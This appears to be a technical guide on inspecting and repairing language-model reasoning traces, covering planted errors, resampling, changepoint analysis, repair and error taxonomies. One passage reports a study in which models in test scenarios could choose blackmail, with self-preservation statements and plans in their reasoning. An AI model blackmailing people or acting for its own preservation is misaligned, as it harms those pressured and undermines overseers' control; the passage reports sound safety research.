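If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 after a cut just before step 6, then *s*₆ is log 3, or about 1.1. This score measures the combined effect of step 6 and everything after it. Subtracting *s*₇ from *s*₆ gives the change in log-probability from step 6 alone.

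Cutting the written steps short leaves only text the model wrote itself, which avoids the problems of unnatural edits. But a model that has to answer early can't finish its work. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first going to answer 20, because each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to 19.

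The model's chance of success rose sharply after that sentence when the researchers let it continue, but not when they forced an immediate answer, presumably because it hadn't yet done the conversion. Across 20 traces, forced answers made calculations look most important, while full continuations gave more weight to plans and expressions of doubt. An inspector who relies on forced answers may therefore blame a calculation for a mistake in the plan behind it.

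In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and looked for the position where this affected the answer most. Late steps had little effect on the answer. They used only traces that ended in correct answers, so the result may not hold for traces that end in wrong answers.

### Planting an error

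Lanham and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one sentence of a chain to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

If the answer changes in this way, the model was using the text at that point. An inspector can also run the reverse test by replacing a wrong step with a correct one, which may correct the answer too. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the step or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The inserted step may also not have been a plausible mistake, since Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of theirs were, but not necessarily all.

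Reasoning models usually recover from planted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some edits added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and others inserted unrelated text. The researchers sampled eight continuations after each edit and counted a recovery if at least five reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often, and early edits reduced recovery more than late ones.

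The recovery was often visible in the text. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". That share jumped immediately after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The models also wrote more after a planted wrong step. Eight of the nine wrote between 9% and 32% more than in their original traces, and the ninth wrote nearly five times as much.

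Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it kept the content the same. It removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested. So when a reasoning model's answer changes after an edit, the cause may be the new wording rather than the new content. An inspector can check for this by also rewording the step without changing what it says.

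Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that when models recover from an error, they often do so without correcting it in their written reasoning. Each trace opened with reasoning that contained a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the model continued from there. Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output ended their reasoning with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. In one case the reasoning ended with $20, and the model then correctly answered $18. These three models corrected the error in writing in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%, and recovered without a written correction in another 20.1%.

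Phan and colleagues found that silent recovery persisted on new, unpublished problems, which suggests that the models had not just memorized the answers. It also persisted when the model could no longer see the question, which suggests that the model was not just solving the problem again after the faulty reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues instead recorded frequent doubt, and the difference may come from where the errors were. Phan and colleagues put theirs at the start, where the model had no earlier work of its own to compare with the false sum.

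Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. On ordinary GSM8K problems it occurred in at most 1.9% of all traces. Most traces had no error to recover from, so a better measure is the rate among traces whose reasoning ended in a wrong result, which was about 5% to 11%. Models tend to make their own errors on problems that are hard for them, whereas researchers usually plant errors in problems the model can solve. Recovery rates from planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how often a model will recover from its own.

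Models without reasoning training also recover less. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four such models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when the error's location was known. Inserting words of doubt did steer them away from wrong paths, which suggests that their main weakness is failing to notice the error.

Yet a model's internal activations may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its written steps. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' activations. The classifier separated right traces from wrong ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to correct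 errors, and all four failed. Phan and colleagues had more success with planted errors, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90% by adjusting its activations. It therefore isn't settled how useful such signals are.

### Replacing a stated value

The effect of a planted error is easier to interpret when the inspector knows what should follow from it. For example, the inspector can change the carry from 1 to 0 in a correct scratchpad for 29 + 57 and let the model finish. The model should answer 76 if it uses the written carry and 86 if it recomputes it. Any other answer points to a separate mistake.

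In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) ran this test on 25 open-weight models. The models had to track the letters A to D in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaced one arrangement with a different valid one and had the model continue. Here is a short made-up example.

| Step | Correct arrangement | Continuation from the edit |
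|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A B D (edited) |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C B A D |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | C B D A |

If the model answers C B D A, it has followed the edit, and if it answers B C D A, it has repaired the edit. The next table shows how often models of different sizes followed the edit. The second column gives the share of unedited runs in which every arrangement was correct up to the point of the edit.

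| Model | Steps right without an edit | Followed the edit | Followed it, where the model's own steps were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 39.6% | 26.7% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14.6% | 6.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 85.2% | 72.5% | 75.8% |

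Larger models followed the written state more often in all three families. This is partly a matter of skill, since a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an edit forward either. But the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right. No model repaired more than 6% of the edits.

Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend. On seven of their eight sets of questions, writing out the steps changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. Larger models also relied less on written steps in addition problems, especially easy ones. Xin attributes the difference to whether a model can answer without written steps. Lanham's larger models often could, so their steps were optional. In the box task, no capable model did better than chance without written steps once there were four or more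 swaps.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models correct and damaged partial solutions to the same math problems, and the larger models lost much less accuracy from the damage. Xin argues that a model can often fix a wrong calculation from information in the question, but would have to silently redo every earlier swap to recover from a box edit. That seems overstated, because the line above the edit still shows the correct earlier arrangement, so the model would have to redo only one swap. The models followed the box edit anyway, which makes their reliance on the latest state more striking.

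A mistake in a written value also seems more likely to reach the answer when the trace states its current value often. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation, and another never did. During testing, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it. Models that wrote the equation often were more accurate in normal use but carried their errors forward more. When 30% of operations were random, the version that wrote every equation solved 190 problems, while the version that wrote none solved 428. Stating values often also gives an inspector more to test.

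Xin tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single task, with Qwen3's longer reasoning mode turned off. Current leading models are far stronger and may be able to track more swaps without writing them down. An inspector can check this by asking the model several times to answer without written steps. If it does no better than chance, it probably needs them. If the answer changes to match an edited step, it depends on the written value, but the model may also be doing other calculations internally.

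### Resampling before and after the step

Resampling leaves the text alone. The inspector takes the prefix that ends just before the suspect step and the prefix that includes it, then draws many rollouts from each. If *V*(*t*) is the prefix value after step *t*, the step's advantage is

*A*(*t*) = *V*(*t*) − *V*(*t* − 1).

In the made-up 16-step trace used earlier to illustrate bisection, the chance of a correct answer fell from 0.48 to 0.06 at step 11, so that step's advantage was −0.42. As with the prefix value, the inspector can also measure advantage toward the answer the trace gave.

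Testing one suspect step takes only two sets of rollouts, but testing every step takes a lot of compute. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence on traces that averaged 144 sentences, or about 14,400 rollouts for a trace of average length. They compared answers from rollouts that kept a sentence with answers from rollouts that replaced it with one that meant something different. Their score measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Unlike advantage, it doesn't show whether the sentence made a particular answer more or less likely.

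In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues measured advantage with 50 rollouts per step. Their first example comes from a trace of several hundred steps on a geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and that it would check. At step 305, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two self-checks read much alike, but step 220 did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. Step 305 uncovered a wrong sign in the point's position and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

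Noise can hide smaller effects, as it can in bisection. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two neighboring prefixes would take about 392 rollouts from each prefix. Noise can also produce false jumps, which are more likely in a trace with hundreds of steps.

Du and colleagues therefore looked for changepoints. They assumed that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool all the rollouts in a stretch. If *K* of the *N* rollouts in a stretch end in the chosen answer, the cost of treating its value as constant is

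*C* = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)], where *p* = *K*/*N*.

A program divides the trace to minimize the total cost plus a penalty for each boundary. Suppose ten steps with a value of 0.5 come before ten steps with a value of 0.9, with 50 rollouts per step. The total cost is about 611 if all 20 steps are treated as one stretch and about 509 if they are split in the middle. The reduction of 102 is much larger than the penalty, which was between 5 and 8 in the study, so the program puts a boundary there.

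Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the value by more than 0.1 and the jump could be placed at exactly that step. To check the method, they split the rollouts in half and repeated the analysis on each half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps chosen from one half also met the criteria in the other, versus 10% to 36% for a test that compared neighboring steps one pair at a time. The method's main weakness is that it can mistake a gradual change for a sudden one. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, it usually credited the whole rise to one of them.

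The researchers applied the method to Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and the share was even lower in its longer reasoning mode. In that mode, 59% of its wrong answers became likely gradually, with no single step responsible for half of the rise. Another 24% became likely suddenly. Even with a perfect test, an inspector may therefore find no single step that caused a reasoning model's wrong answer.

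Sometimes, too, no step in a trace affects the answer. When Du and colleagues asked the smallest model to judge moral dilemmas, 58% of its responses had at least one step that did. When they added a hint about the answer to the prompt, the figure dropped to 15%, because the answer was mostly settled before the reasoning began.

### Whether a reader can tell which steps mattered

Du and colleagues tested whether models could identify consequential steps from the text alone, which would leave little need for rollouts. Ordinary language models did poorly. The researchers then trained critics on the rollout results. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the critics' most confident choices (the top 0.5% of steps) were consequential. Noise in the rollouts would limit even a perfect critic to about 61%. In traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% of the critics' most confident choices were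 consequential, although the limit there was 72%.

This is fairly encouraging for debugging, which usually starts with a wrong answer. But some of the success may be superficial, because in many wrong answers the consequential step was the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot but doesn't explain the mistake. The critics also did worse at finding the steps that changed the chance of a correct answer, which is what someone repairing a trace cares about.

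The poor results on right answers matter when an inspector compares a failed trace with a successful one to learn what the model did differently. The successful trace may contain a dozen self-checks, and reading them is unlikely to reveal which one led to the right answer. Reading is also unlikely to reveal when a right answer depended on a lucky turn. In both cases the inspector will probably need rollouts.

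### Unnatural edits and redundant steps

Planted errors and edited values put text in the trace that the model might never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in test scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. They wrote some by hand or took them from other traces, and got the rest by resampling the model at the insertion point and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning.

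Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects on the model's final action than handwritten or borrowed ones, whose effects were small and unstable. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the text around them, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. If a handwritten edit changes nothing, the inspector should try again with a sentence the model produced itself. This may be less of a problem for edits in a fixed format. A wrong arrangement of boxes looks just like a right one, which may be why the models in Xin's experiment followed it so readily.

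A model can also write a step again after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to resample before a sentence's content stayed out of the trace, then measured the effect of its absence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect on that choice. Simply deleting sentences would not have revealed this difference, because the model often restored the plan later in the trace.

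Repetition causes a similar problem in arithmetic. If a model writes the same wrong subtotal twice, correcting only one copy may leave the answer unchanged because the model can still use the other. Each copy then seems not to affect the answer, so the inspector has to change both together.

Finally, a step can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression piece by piece and always gets it right. The result depends on each piece, but writing a piece doesn't change the chance of success, which was already 100%. The same is true of the carry in 29 + 57 if the model always writes it. Resampling would give that step a score of zero, but changing the written carry to 0 might well change the answer to 76.

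## Repairing one answer at its wrong step

Once an inspector has found an uncorrected error that affected the answer, they can repair the trace. They keep the correct steps before the error, delete everything after it, replace the wrong step with a correct one and let the model continue. Deleting the later steps keeps the model from copying its old conclusion. The inspector then checks the new answer without relying on the trace, for example with a calculator, a set of tests or a different method.

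Users of a commercial chatbot can't edit the model's partial solution and have it continue from there, but they can quote the wrong step in a new message and ask for a new solution.

### One repair from start to finish

In the cosine example from ProcessBench, the model had to find an *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°, but it dropped a minus sign at its third step. The right-hand column shows a repair with a made-up continuation.

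| Step | Original trace (abridged) | Repaired trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | cos 568° = cos 208° | Kept |
| 3 | cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos(−28°) | Replaced: cos 208° = −cos(180° − 208°) = −cos(−28°) |
| 4 | cos(−28°) = cos 28° | New: −cos(−28°) = −cos 28° = cos(180° − 28°) = cos 152° |
| Answer | 28 | 152 |

A calculator gives about −0.883 for both cos 568° and cos 152°, and +0.883 for cos 28°, so the new answer is right.

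The inspector changed only the sign. They could have written "cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°", which is also true, but then the model would only have had to copy the answer. The inspector should also let the model continue a few times from step 2 without the corrected line. If it usually gets 152 anyway, the original error was a slip and the edit made little difference.

### Finding errors and correcting them

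Early work suggested that models were better at correcting errors than at finding them. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words. They asked five models to identify the first wrong step in each trace or say there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

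The researchers then gave the software the true location of the error without describing it. The software had PaLM 2 write up to eight new versions of the wrong step, picked one that differed from the original, and had the model finish the answer from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Going back to a random step instead fixed only 5% to 22%.

The procedure also spoiled some right answers whose traces contained a mistake. If *a* is the original accuracy, *g* the share of wrong answers fixed and *l* the share of right answers lost, the new accuracy is

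*a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*g*,

which is an improvement only if *a* < *g*/(*g* + *l*). On the task of tracking swapped objects, *g* was 0.439 and *l* was 0.067, so the threshold is about 87%. A model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The value of *l* is rough, since it comes from three lost answers out of 45.

Models have since become much better at finding errors. As recently as September 2025, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reported that they struggled to find them even when given the reference solution. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The score combines the share of wrong steps a model flags with the share of right steps it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, though Opus missed more than a third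 of the wrong steps. Three copies of the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B that debated their findings scored 82.3, at about a sixth of Opus's cost.

Finding errors in long traces remains difficult. On DeltaBench, a set of long traces from several fields, GPT-5.4 scored only 61.8, while flagging steps by coin toss would score about 50. DeltaBench also counts useless passages as errors, which may partly explain the low score.

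Those models date from early 2026. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had the newer GPT-6 Astra locate errors in failed traces and write a minimal repair for each. When another OpenAI model audited a sample of 48, it confirmed 87.5% of the locations and 78.6% of the repairs. For a leading model told that an answer is wrong, finding the error may therefore no longer be harder than fixing it. The sample is small, though, and two models from one company may overlook the same mistakes.

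### Choosing what to tell the model

The inspector can rewrite the wrong step, tell the model only which step is wrong, ask it to review the whole answer, or have it start again. Rewriting the step takes the most knowledge and usually helps the most.

Li and colleagues tested rewriting on a search task in which a model must record whether each state it reaches is new or already visited. They took 767 failed traces whose first error was in this label and had the original model continue each one from just before the error. The model succeeded in 16.5% of continuations without help and in 45.4% when the researchers supplied the whole corrected line. Supplying only the right label worked almost as well, at 44.5%, so a short correction can be enough if it settles the point the model got wrong.

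Wang and colleagues compared telling a model only where a possible error was with also giving it a diagnosis. A panel of models flagged possible errors in 877 traces that Nemotron-3-Super, an open-weight Nvidia model, had written for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nemotron then tried each problem again from scratch with its old trace in view.

| Feedback | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost |
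|---|---|---|
| Flagged steps only | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 27 of 505 (5.3%) |
| Flagged steps, diagnosis and severity | 181 of 372 (48.7%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) |

The diagnosis clearly helped, but some diagnoses included the corrected value. The study also had no group that tried again without feedback. Nemotron had initially solved 80% of the problems, so a fresh attempt alone might have fixed many of the wrong answers.

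*MMErroR* (2026) found a similar order on 200 questions about images. Showing a model the faulty reasoning hardly helped, marking the wrong step helped a little, and naming the type of error helped most.

Asking a model for a general review of its work is the least promising choice. In *ExComm*'s tests, asking agents to revise their own work changed average accuracy from 34.1% to 33.8% for one model and from 49.2% to 50.2% for another. Running four independent attempts raised it to 39.8% and 56.7%, but used more computation.

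One reason may be that models overlook errors in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error presented as someone else's but not the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. An inspector who wants a general review could therefore present the trace as another person's work, or add "Wait" after the suspect step.

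Generating a new answer from scratch doesn't require finding the wrong step, so it makes sense to try this first on a problem the model often solves. It is much less useful when the model almost always fails.

### Replacement steps that the model writes itself

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model repair its own failed attempts at very hard problems. The model received the problem, a reference solution and its failed attempt. It checked the attempt step by step for the first critical error, a factual or logical mistake that derails the reasoning and that no later step corrects. It then wrote a replacement step meant to point toward the solution without stating the answer. The researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer.

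They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, sampling 32 rollouts per problem from each starting point.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 |
| Question and correct prefix | 31 |
| The same, with the original wrong step | 29 |
| The same, with a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 |
| The same, with a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 |
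| The same, with a replacement by a larger model that had the reference solution | 101 |

The paper also reports that the replacement step raised average accuracy 22-fold, from 0.07% to 1.56%. The lower figure can't be right, because 29 problems were solved at least once, which means at least 0.27% of the 10,688 rollouts succeeded. The counts of solved problems are therefore safer to use.

In this experiment, keeping the correct prefix worked no better than starting again. It did help in an earlier experiment with a different small model, where Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors. The small model solved 120 of 235 problems from the correct prefix, compared with 98 from the question alone and 145 with a replacement step. The difference may arise because some correct prefixes commit the model to an approach it can't finish.

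### Training on corrections

Yang and colleagues then trained the model on its repairs so that it would make fewer such errors when it had no reference solution. They kept only replacements that led to at least one correct answer in 32 rollouts, which left 1,076 problems. They trained the model to reproduce the correct prefix and the replacement step, but not the continuation, because including the continuation made later results worse. After this training, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning.

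On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so it could account for most of the gain. The paper's overall averages, 33.7 with the repairs and 28.3 without, include the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the averages come to 34.9 and 32.0. Training on whole reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave 21.2, below the original model's 25.1.

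The method needs reference solutions and a model that follows the repair instructions. A Qwen model of similar size with more reasoning training sometimes started solving the problem instead of writing a replacement. The content of the feedback may matter less in training than in a single repair. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) trained a model on its own failures in financial reasoning, using the error's location and a short critique, and found that the content of the critique was largely unnecessary.

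*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead trains models to notice a wrong step just after writing it. In the first stage, the model sees a correct prefix and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. In the second, the wrong step is already in the text, and the model learns to prefer a correction to a step that builds on the error. Let *h* be the text so far, including the wrong step, *c* the correction and *w* the step that carries on regardless. Training reduces

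−log σ(β[log(π(*c* | *h*)/π₀(*c* | *h*)) − log(π(*w* | *h*)/π₀(*w* | *h*))]).

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training, and π₀ gives those of a frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model favors *c* over *w* more than the frozen copy does.

The second stage used 8,416 examples. In one version, GPT-4o added an explanation of each error. With those explanations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on four benchmarks rose from 65.0% to 70.4%, but the first stage alone had already raised it to 69.8%. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 63.9% to 65.2%, and the first stage alone did not improve it. Gains were generally smaller for the newer general-purpose models, perhaps because they already corrected themselves more often.

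### When a repair misleads

A right answer after a repair doesn't always mean that the model could do the rest of the work. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the model had to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. At step 14 it wrongly claimed that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat, and it went on to answer "infinity". The replacement step mentions a sequence of 0s and 1s that never settles into repetition and has exactly *k* + 1 distinct blocks of length *k*. This step passed the check for leaked answers because it doesn't contain the correct answer, 2,026, but the model only had to substitute 2,025 for *k* to get it.

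Li and colleagues excluded repairs that revealed the answer. An inspector can also give the model only the question and the replacement line, as a hint. If the model answers correctly as often as it did after the repair, the line alone may account for most of the repair's success. For factual errors, *From Architecture to Output* (2026) has a useful control that inserts the correct fact in one edit and a plausible but wrong alternative in another. If both edits remove the later errors, the correct fact was probably not what helped.

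A repair may also leave the answer unchanged because the model ignored the edit or because the step never mattered. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps depended on which others and found that 79.6% of errors in reasoning traces had no connection to the final answer. Tyen and colleagues show a trace where the model leaves "hypochlorite" out of a sorted list at its fourth step but puts it in the right place in its answer, so repairing that step would not change the result.

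The model may also make another mistake after a successful edit. Li and colleagues repaired single errors that the models tended to repeat when tested on that step alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 41.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 4.5% to 27.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the gains were only 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points. The GPQA results rest on just 41 and 22 repairs, but the larger gains there make sense because these models normally solve about nine in ten GPQA questions and at most about a third of the exam questions.

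If the answer is still wrong, the inspector should read the new continuation before rejecting the repair. If the continuation contains a new error, the inspector can repair that error the same way, keeping count of the edits because after five replacement lines the solution may be more the inspector's than the model's. If the same error returns, its cause may come before the repaired step.

### Repairing an agent's run

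Cutting an agent's log back to an earlier step doesn't undo the actions the agent took after that step. If an inspector cuts the log just before the agent sent an email and lets the agent continue, it has no record of the email and may send it again. If the agent deleted a file after the wrong step, the shortened log will omit the deletion, so the agent may assume the file still exists.

The ordinary procedure therefore works only where the inspector can also restore the agent's surroundings, as in a test environment. In live use, the inspector should first stop the agent and list everything it has changed since the wrong step. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but a mistaken email may need a second email correcting it, and a person should approve that email.

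The inspector should then leave the log intact and add a note recording which step was wrong, what they have undone and the current state. They should also correct any notes that the agent keeps, since a false fact there can affect later actions. *ExComm* appends corrections to an agent's notes instead of overwriting them, so that the agent can still recover if a correction is wrong. The inspector should check the result in the mailbox, file or booking itself, because the agent's report of success could also be mistaken.

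## Sorting errors into types and finding which recur

Correcting one answer doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake on another problem. To prevent recurring mistakes, the inspector first has to find out which ones are common by reading many failed traces, sorting the first wrong step in each into an error type, and counting the steps of each type. An error type is a class of mistakes with the same form, such as a dropped carry in arithmetic.

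### Choosing which traces to read

The failures that people remember or report tend to be the odd ones, so the inspector should draw the sample at random. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sampled 125 failed agent runs from each of four benchmarks, using a fixed scrambled order of their ID numbers so that a run's content didn't affect whether it was picked. Equal samples make the benchmarks easy to compare, but one benchmark produced 59% of all the failures and only a quarter of the sample, so its runs would need more weight in any overall percentages.

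Thirty random failures are enough to notice most common types. A type behind one failure in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Estimating how common a type is requires reading more failures. A scratchpad for a sum can be read quickly, but Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentRx* that annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes for an average agent run. At that rate, 60 runs would take at least 20 hours.

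The failures should also come from the system the inspector wants to improve. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 1,196 agent failures from GitHub with 397 from research papers. Failures of outside tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% and 8.1%, respectively. Presumably programmers report whatever breaks their software and researchers write about reasoning, so neither set of percentages will fit a third system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose early list of error types omitted the most common failures in its own traces.

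### Faults outside the reasoning

Some failures don't come from a wrong step. The prompt may be ambiguous, the output may hit a length limit, or the scoring program may reject a correct answer. The inspector should set these failures aside before sorting the rest, because they need different fixes and can make up most of the count.

Nye and colleagues found an extreme case in their few-shot test on small Python programs. Each of the three worked traces in the prompt ended by assigning the result to a variable called `output`, and the scoring program checked the last line for that name. The model kept using `v0`, the variable name inside the function. For a function that adds 2 to its input, doubles the result and multiplies by 1, it correctly went from 8 to 10 to 20, then wrote `"v0": 20` instead of `"output": 20`.

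Accuracy was roughly zero when scored this way, but 26.5% (53 of the 200 test problems) when the researchers checked the value of `v0` instead. Sorting the original failures would have produced one huge type, from which no one could tell whether the model could trace a program. Only the other 147 problems were worth reading for tracing errors.

Whether the scoring was at fault depends on what the trace is for. If another program has to read `output`, the model did fail. Relaxing a rule after seeing the results can also inflate the score of a method the researchers favor, so it is best to report both the strict and relaxed scores, as Nye and colleagues did.

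Errors caused by length limits are easier to detect. For human-written programs, Nye and colleagues counted only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose correct traces fit in the 512 tokens the model could write. In each of the other 288, the correct trace for at least one input was too long. Excluding these tasks keeps failures caused by the length limit out of the error count, but the accuracy then applies only to programs with short traces.

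Even careful filtering leaves some answers that aren't reasoning errors. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted 583 supposedly wrong answers that a Llama model gave to MATH problems. They had already removed cut-off outputs and correct answers written differently, such as −√2 + 1 for 1 − √2, but they still found 15 cases where the dataset was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable. In another 37, the model reached the right result but copied the wrong value into its final answer, a mistake that a check on the reasoning wouldn't prevent.

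### From notes to types

For each remaining failure, the inspector finds the first wrong step that the model never corrected and describes it in one plain sentence. "The model wrote 6 for 9 + 7 but left the carry at 0" is more useful than "arithmetic error", because the inspector can still group it in several ways later.

Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in an agent's run, then pick the earliest one the agent didn't recover from. For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators worked backward from the failing test, asking which earlier decision had led to each step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds a check that works in either direction, which is to ask whether the later failure could still have happened in the same way if this step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If so, the inspector has probably marked a symptom.

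The next task is to group the notes. Li, Bahsoon and Chen merged labels for the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, telltale signs or remedy. By these rules, "left the carry at 0" and "forgot to carry the one" belong together, while "wrote the carry but didn't add it" is a separate type.

Barke and colleagues revised their categories until new runs showed no new kinds of failure. They then finalized the definitions and relabeled the earlier runs, which would otherwise have kept labels from an outdated version of the list.

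A second person should then label a share of the failures without seeing the first person's labels. For *CodeTracer*, this was a random 15% of the traces. The inspector can then calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 18 of 40 failures as dropped carries and agree on 34 of the 40. Then *p*ₒ is 0.85, *p*ₑ is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and κ is about 0.70.

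Low agreement between annotators usually means the definitions are unclear. Li, Bahsoon and Chen began with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote their definitions, a second annotator reached 0.65 to 0.71 on 150 GitHub failures. Three annotators working for Barke and colleagues averaged 0.89 on 30 runs. High agreement shows only that annotators apply the definitions the same way, and they may all make the same mistake.

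Annotators can find it harder to agree on the type of an error than on where it occurred. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators agreed more on the kind of event at which a run failed (kappa 0.81) than on the category of failure (0.62). Models also disagree about where errors occur. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models looked for the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. They agreed unanimously on 51% of the failures, and 26% needed manual review.

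### Reading correct answers as well

A feature that appears in most failures may appear in most successes too, so the inspector should label some correct answers in the same way. For example, in the agent runs that Fan and colleagues collected, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 200 long sums wrong, and in 27 of those failures the first uncorrected error is a dropped carry. The inspector also finds a dropped carry in the traces for 3 of the 140 right answers. Then 27 of the 30 traces with a dropped carry ended in a wrong answer (90%), compared with 33 of the 170 without one (19%).

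Suppose that 50 of the 60 failures (83%) start by restating the problem, as do 118 of the 140 right answers (84%). Restating the problem then doesn't distinguish failures from right answers. Neither did the `v0` ending, since traces with correct values had it too.

The comparison can't prove that the dropped carries caused the failures, because longer sums offer more chances both to drop a carry and to go wrong in other ways. Comparing sums of equal length helps, and so does editing the carry in a few traces to see whether the answer changes.

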